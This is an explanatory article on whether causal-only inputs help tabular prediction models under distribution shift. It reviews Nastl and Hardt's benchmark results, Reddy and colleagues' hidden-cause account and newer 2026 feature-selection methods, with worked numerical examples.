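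The choice of inputs makes a large difference for income but only about one percentage point for diabetes. Most people do not have diabetes, so a model that never predicts it is already right most of the time.

### Accuracy with each set of inputs

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, with methods ranging from ensembles of decision trees to IRM. Within each method, they chose the settings by accuracy on the training groups. Allowing for sampling error, the models with all inputs were the most accurate on both the training and test groups in all 16 tasks, and models with the arguably causal inputs did at least as well as those with only the causal ones. In seven tasks, the models with only causal inputs did little more than predict the more common outcome for everybody.

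Because a less accurate predictor might still be more stable, the drop in accuracy between the training and test groups also matters. In seven tasks, this drop was significantly smaller with all inputs than with only the causal ones. The causal inputs did better on this measure only for predicting deaths in hospital, where the model predicted survival for everyone. In 15 tasks, the drop with all inputs was indistinguishable from the drop with the arguably causal ones.

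A change in how common the outcome is can also affect these figures, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with *balanced accuracy*. This is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, and any constant prediction scores 50% on it. Their conclusions did not change.

In *When Shift Happens* (2025; ICLR 2026), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues reused the three sets of inputs on eight of the tasks. The table shows average accuracies on the test groups, with randomly chosen settings for each method.

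| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the largest group loss) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (penalises differences in loss between environments) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

XGBoost is 7.1 points more accurate with the full set than with the causal set, and adding the arguably causal inputs accounts for 6.8 of those points. The remaining inputs add only 0.3 points, and they slightly lower the accuracy of three of the other methods. The strict definition of a cause therefore seems to have lowered accuracy much more than leaving out the clear effects of the outcome did. But this doesn't show that the gain came from additional causes, because some arguably causal inputs, such as BMI in the diabetes task,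 may partly be effects.

### Were the shifts too mild?

The least-squares predictor in the thermometer example beats the causal one until the thermometer becomes very unreliable. The same could be true here if the associations between the outcome and its effects changed only moderately between groups.

Models that used only the anti-causal inputs did no better than a constant prediction on the training groups in any of the five tasks, and in two tasks they did extremely badly on the test group. Something these models relied on had therefore changed, which rules out the simplest version of the objection, that nothing relevant shifted. Yet adding the anti-causal inputs to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy on the test group in all five tasks. The shifts may have been too weak to make the extra inputs harmful.

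Nastl and Hardt's simulations support that possibility. They shifted the causes, the effects, the outcome and the hidden variables by up to 10 units. Using all inputs gave the best accuracy except when only the effects shifted and the shift was strong, in which case the causal inputs did better. This agrees with the finding about misspecified benchmarks that a spurious association must reverse or become very weak to expose a model that relies on it.

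Nastl and Hardt also suggest a reason why ordinary training might be enough. If the groups contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best classifier for one group is also the best for the others. This holds if the proportions depend only on the inputs, but it can fail if they also depend on the outcome, as in label shift.

### Causes missing from the data

The theory that Nastl and Hardt set out to test assumes that the inputs include every parent of the outcome. This is clearly doubtful in some of the tasks. For example, the diabetes data do not include age, a major risk factor.

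The way the benchmark splits the data can make the problem worse. In the hypertension task, the test group consists of people who are overweight or obese. Nastl and Hardt name obesity as an influence on hypertension, but the inputs do not include BMI. The unemployment task likewise splits people by education and leaves education out of the inputs. Selecting people by a parent of the outcome is a valid way to create a test set, but a model without that parent among its inputs no longer has a stable relation to learn. The worst-case result therefore does not apply to the "causal predictor" in these tasks.

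An input that is neither a cause nor an effect can then help by serving as a proxy for a missing cause. Nastl and Hardt removed such inputs one at a time, and accuracy on the test group fell significantly without several of them, including marital status in the income task and the state in the hypertension task. They suggest that these inputs carry information about people's social and economic circumstances.

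In the earlier exercise example, health (H) is hidden and affects both exercise (X) and fitness (Y), with Y = X + H + noise. Suppose we also observe a questionnaire score P, which equals H plus noise of variance 0.25 and has no effect on fitness. The best linear rule for predicting Y from X and P is then 7X/6 + 2P/3. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Change in the test data | Causal rule (Y = X) | Least squares on X | Least squares on X and P |
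|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| Everybody's health improves by 2 units | 6 | 2.5 | 1.28 |
| A lottery assigns exercise | 2 | 2.5 | 1.28 |
| The questionnaire scores everybody 2 units too high | 2 | 1.5 | 2.94 |

The mechanism for fitness stays the same in all four rows. The questionnaire protects the third rule against changes in health and exercise but makes it vulnerable to changes in the questionnaire. If real groups mostly differ in hidden causes, a model with all inputs will usually perform best, although a tester could still make it fail.

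Reddy and colleagues argue that shifts in hidden common causes explain Nastl and Hardt's result, and they find in simulations that adding stand-ins for such causes reduces the error. They also claim a general formula for cases where a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the outcome. In it, the information a prediction carries about the outcome equals the information the model's features carry about the outcome *within* each environment, minus whatever the prediction does not use. From this they conclude that a model should learn relations specific to each environment instead of a single invariant one.

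The formula does not hold in general. Suppose that a hidden policy is absent in one state and present in another, and that a yes-or-no input matches the policy 90% of the time. The outcome is positive with probability 0.9 if both the policy and the input are present, 0.1 if neither is, and 0.5 otherwise. A prediction that repeats the input keeps all of the input's information. It carries 0.42 bits of information about the outcome when the two states are pooled, but only 0.06 bits within each state. The formula equates these two amounts. The simulations and examples such as the questionnaire therefore support the hidden-cause explanation better than the formula does.

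Reddy and colleagues also looked for support in the real data with a measure they call *sign consistency*. They move from a smaller set of inputs to a larger one and count how often a quantity in their theory changes in the helpful direction when accuracy improves. For information within environments, sign consistency was 0.89 with XGBoost and 0.75 with the neural network. But a larger set of inputs can never contain less information about the outcome, and the larger sets usually gave more accurate predictions, so sign consistency should be high whether or not hidden causes are responsible.

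*Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a second ICLR paper from the same group, by Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, applies a similar explanation to boosting, the technique behind XGBoost. It attributes boosting's success on tabular data whose distribution has shifted partly to an ability to infer stable environments when hidden causes shift.

### Changes in the outcome's own mechanism

Causal effects can differ between places. Nastl and Hardt give the example that smaller classes may improve teaching outcomes in Tennessee but do so much less in California. Reddy and colleagues mention that eligibility rules for food stamps vary by state, so similar households in different states can have different chances of receiving them. If the graph does not include those rules as a parent of the outcome, moving to another state is an invalid intervention, and the causal predictor loses its guarantee.

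The sepsis task has a different flaw. It separates patients by length of stay in intensive care, which sepsis can increase. Selecting patients by an effect of the outcome breaks Peters and colleagues' rule for splitting data and can change how sepsis relates to its causes, even if the biology is the same.

To measure such changes, Reddy and colleagues estimated how much information a person's group gives about the outcome once the inputs are known. This quantity, which they call *concept shift*, is zero if the relation between the inputs and the outcome is the same in every group. Their estimates for seven of the eight data sets lie between 1.9 and 2.1, which cannot be right because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information.

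A basic identity of information theory gives the concept shift from the three other quantities that they report:

concept shift = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E),

where E is the group and I(Y; E) is the information that the group gives about the outcome. If their other estimates are accurate, the concept shift is only 0.02 for unemployment and 0.05 for food stamps, but 0.24 for hypertension and 0.42 for public health insurance. The insurance task splits people by disability status, which the models do not see. So the relation probably did change in some tasks, but these figures cannot distinguish a changed mechanism from a missing cause, since both alter the relation between the outcome and the recorded inputs.

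A changed mechanism removes the reason to expect the causal predictor to perform better, but it doesn't explain why a model with all inputs outperforms it, since that model faces the same change. The additional inputs could help by standing in for missing causes.

### Mistakes in the sorting

Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they probably misclassified some inputs. To see whether this mattered, they removed each causal input in turn and added each of the other inputs in turn to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs in each of 14 tasks. In all but one task, no reduced set gave significantly better accuracy on the test group than the full set.

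These checks make it unlikely that one misplaced input is responsible, but they are weaker evidence against several mistakes at once. The 23 inputs of the income task have about 8.4 million subsets. If one of these is the true set of causal parents, and every subset is equally likely to be drawn, 500 draws have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of including it. The random subsets therefore show that sets better than the full one are uncommon, but they don't show that the true parents would do badly.

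The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy at new schools, even though the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt could not explain the result, but they found that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools. A model may therefore have learned too little about skills that were rare in training to extrapolate to the new schools.

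Causal discovery algorithms returned no set of inputs that did better than the arguably causal ones. ICP returned parents in one of six tasks, the PC algorithm in four of 14, and FCI, which allows for hidden causes, in one of 14. PC and FCI both returned high blood pressure as the only parent of diabetes, although medical research suggests that diabetes causes high blood pressure instead.

In the eight tasks with enough training groups, IRM and four other causal training methods also never beat ordinary models given the arguably causal inputs. Their results mostly fell between those of ordinary models given the causal inputs and those of ordinary models given the arguably causal inputs. The methods may have found similar features, but Nastl and Hardt note that they may also have been poor predictors.

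### Newer methods that report gains

Two papers from 2026 report better results for methods that use causal ideas less strictly. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds new features, and does not discard every input that is not a cause. In tests on census data, its models kept 91.4–95.2% of their original performance when the data shifted from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a rival method that built features from correlations did worse than the unmodified inputs. But the share of performance kept is a poor measure on its own, because a model that always makes the same prediction keeps 100% of its accuracy if the outcome stays equally common.

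*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) searches for a subset of inputs that gives a low average loss and little variation in loss between environments. It reports higher OOD accuracy than competing methods on real tabular data. This does not contradict Nastl and Hardt's main finding, because a subset chosen for stability can include effects of the outcome and stand-ins for hidden causes. The result suggests that a directed search may find useful subsets that 500 random draws miss. Both papers evaluate their own methods, so independent comparisons with well-tuned models on all inputs would be more convincing.

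### Worst cases and forecasts

Nastl and Hardt stress that their findings do not contradict the theory. A predictor can do worse than others on all 16 natural shifts and still have the lowest possible loss on the worst shift. Similarly, in the thermometer example, no number of tests at new altitudes would show what happens when the thermometer sticks.

The findings do matter for anyone who treats a worst-case test as a forecast. Least squares has a lower average error than the causal predictor unless more than 52% of towns have stuck thermometers and the rest have working ones. If the faulty thermometers read in reverse instead, the threshold is about 13%. A test with a broken thermometer shows how large the error would be, but a developer also needs to know how often thermometers break.

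Natural shifts can help estimate that frequency, but 16 tasks are few. Even if they were a random sample of prediction problems, finding no wins for the causal inputs would be compatible, at the 95% level, with wins in up to 17% of problems. The true uncertainty is larger because researchers chose these data sets for other reasons and four of the tasks use the same census survey.

Rare changes may also be absent from every available data set until they happen. Nastl and Hardt describe a study of models trained on a hospital's records from 2001 and 2002 and tested on later years. In 2008, the hospital's information system changed how it recorded measurements, and the models that used the raw records became much less accurate. Models held up surprisingly well if experts had first grouped different records of the same bodily quantity. Testing on another year before 2008 could not have exposed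 this weakness, but a tester could have found it earlier by changing how the old records stored each measurement while leaving the patients' outcomes unchanged.
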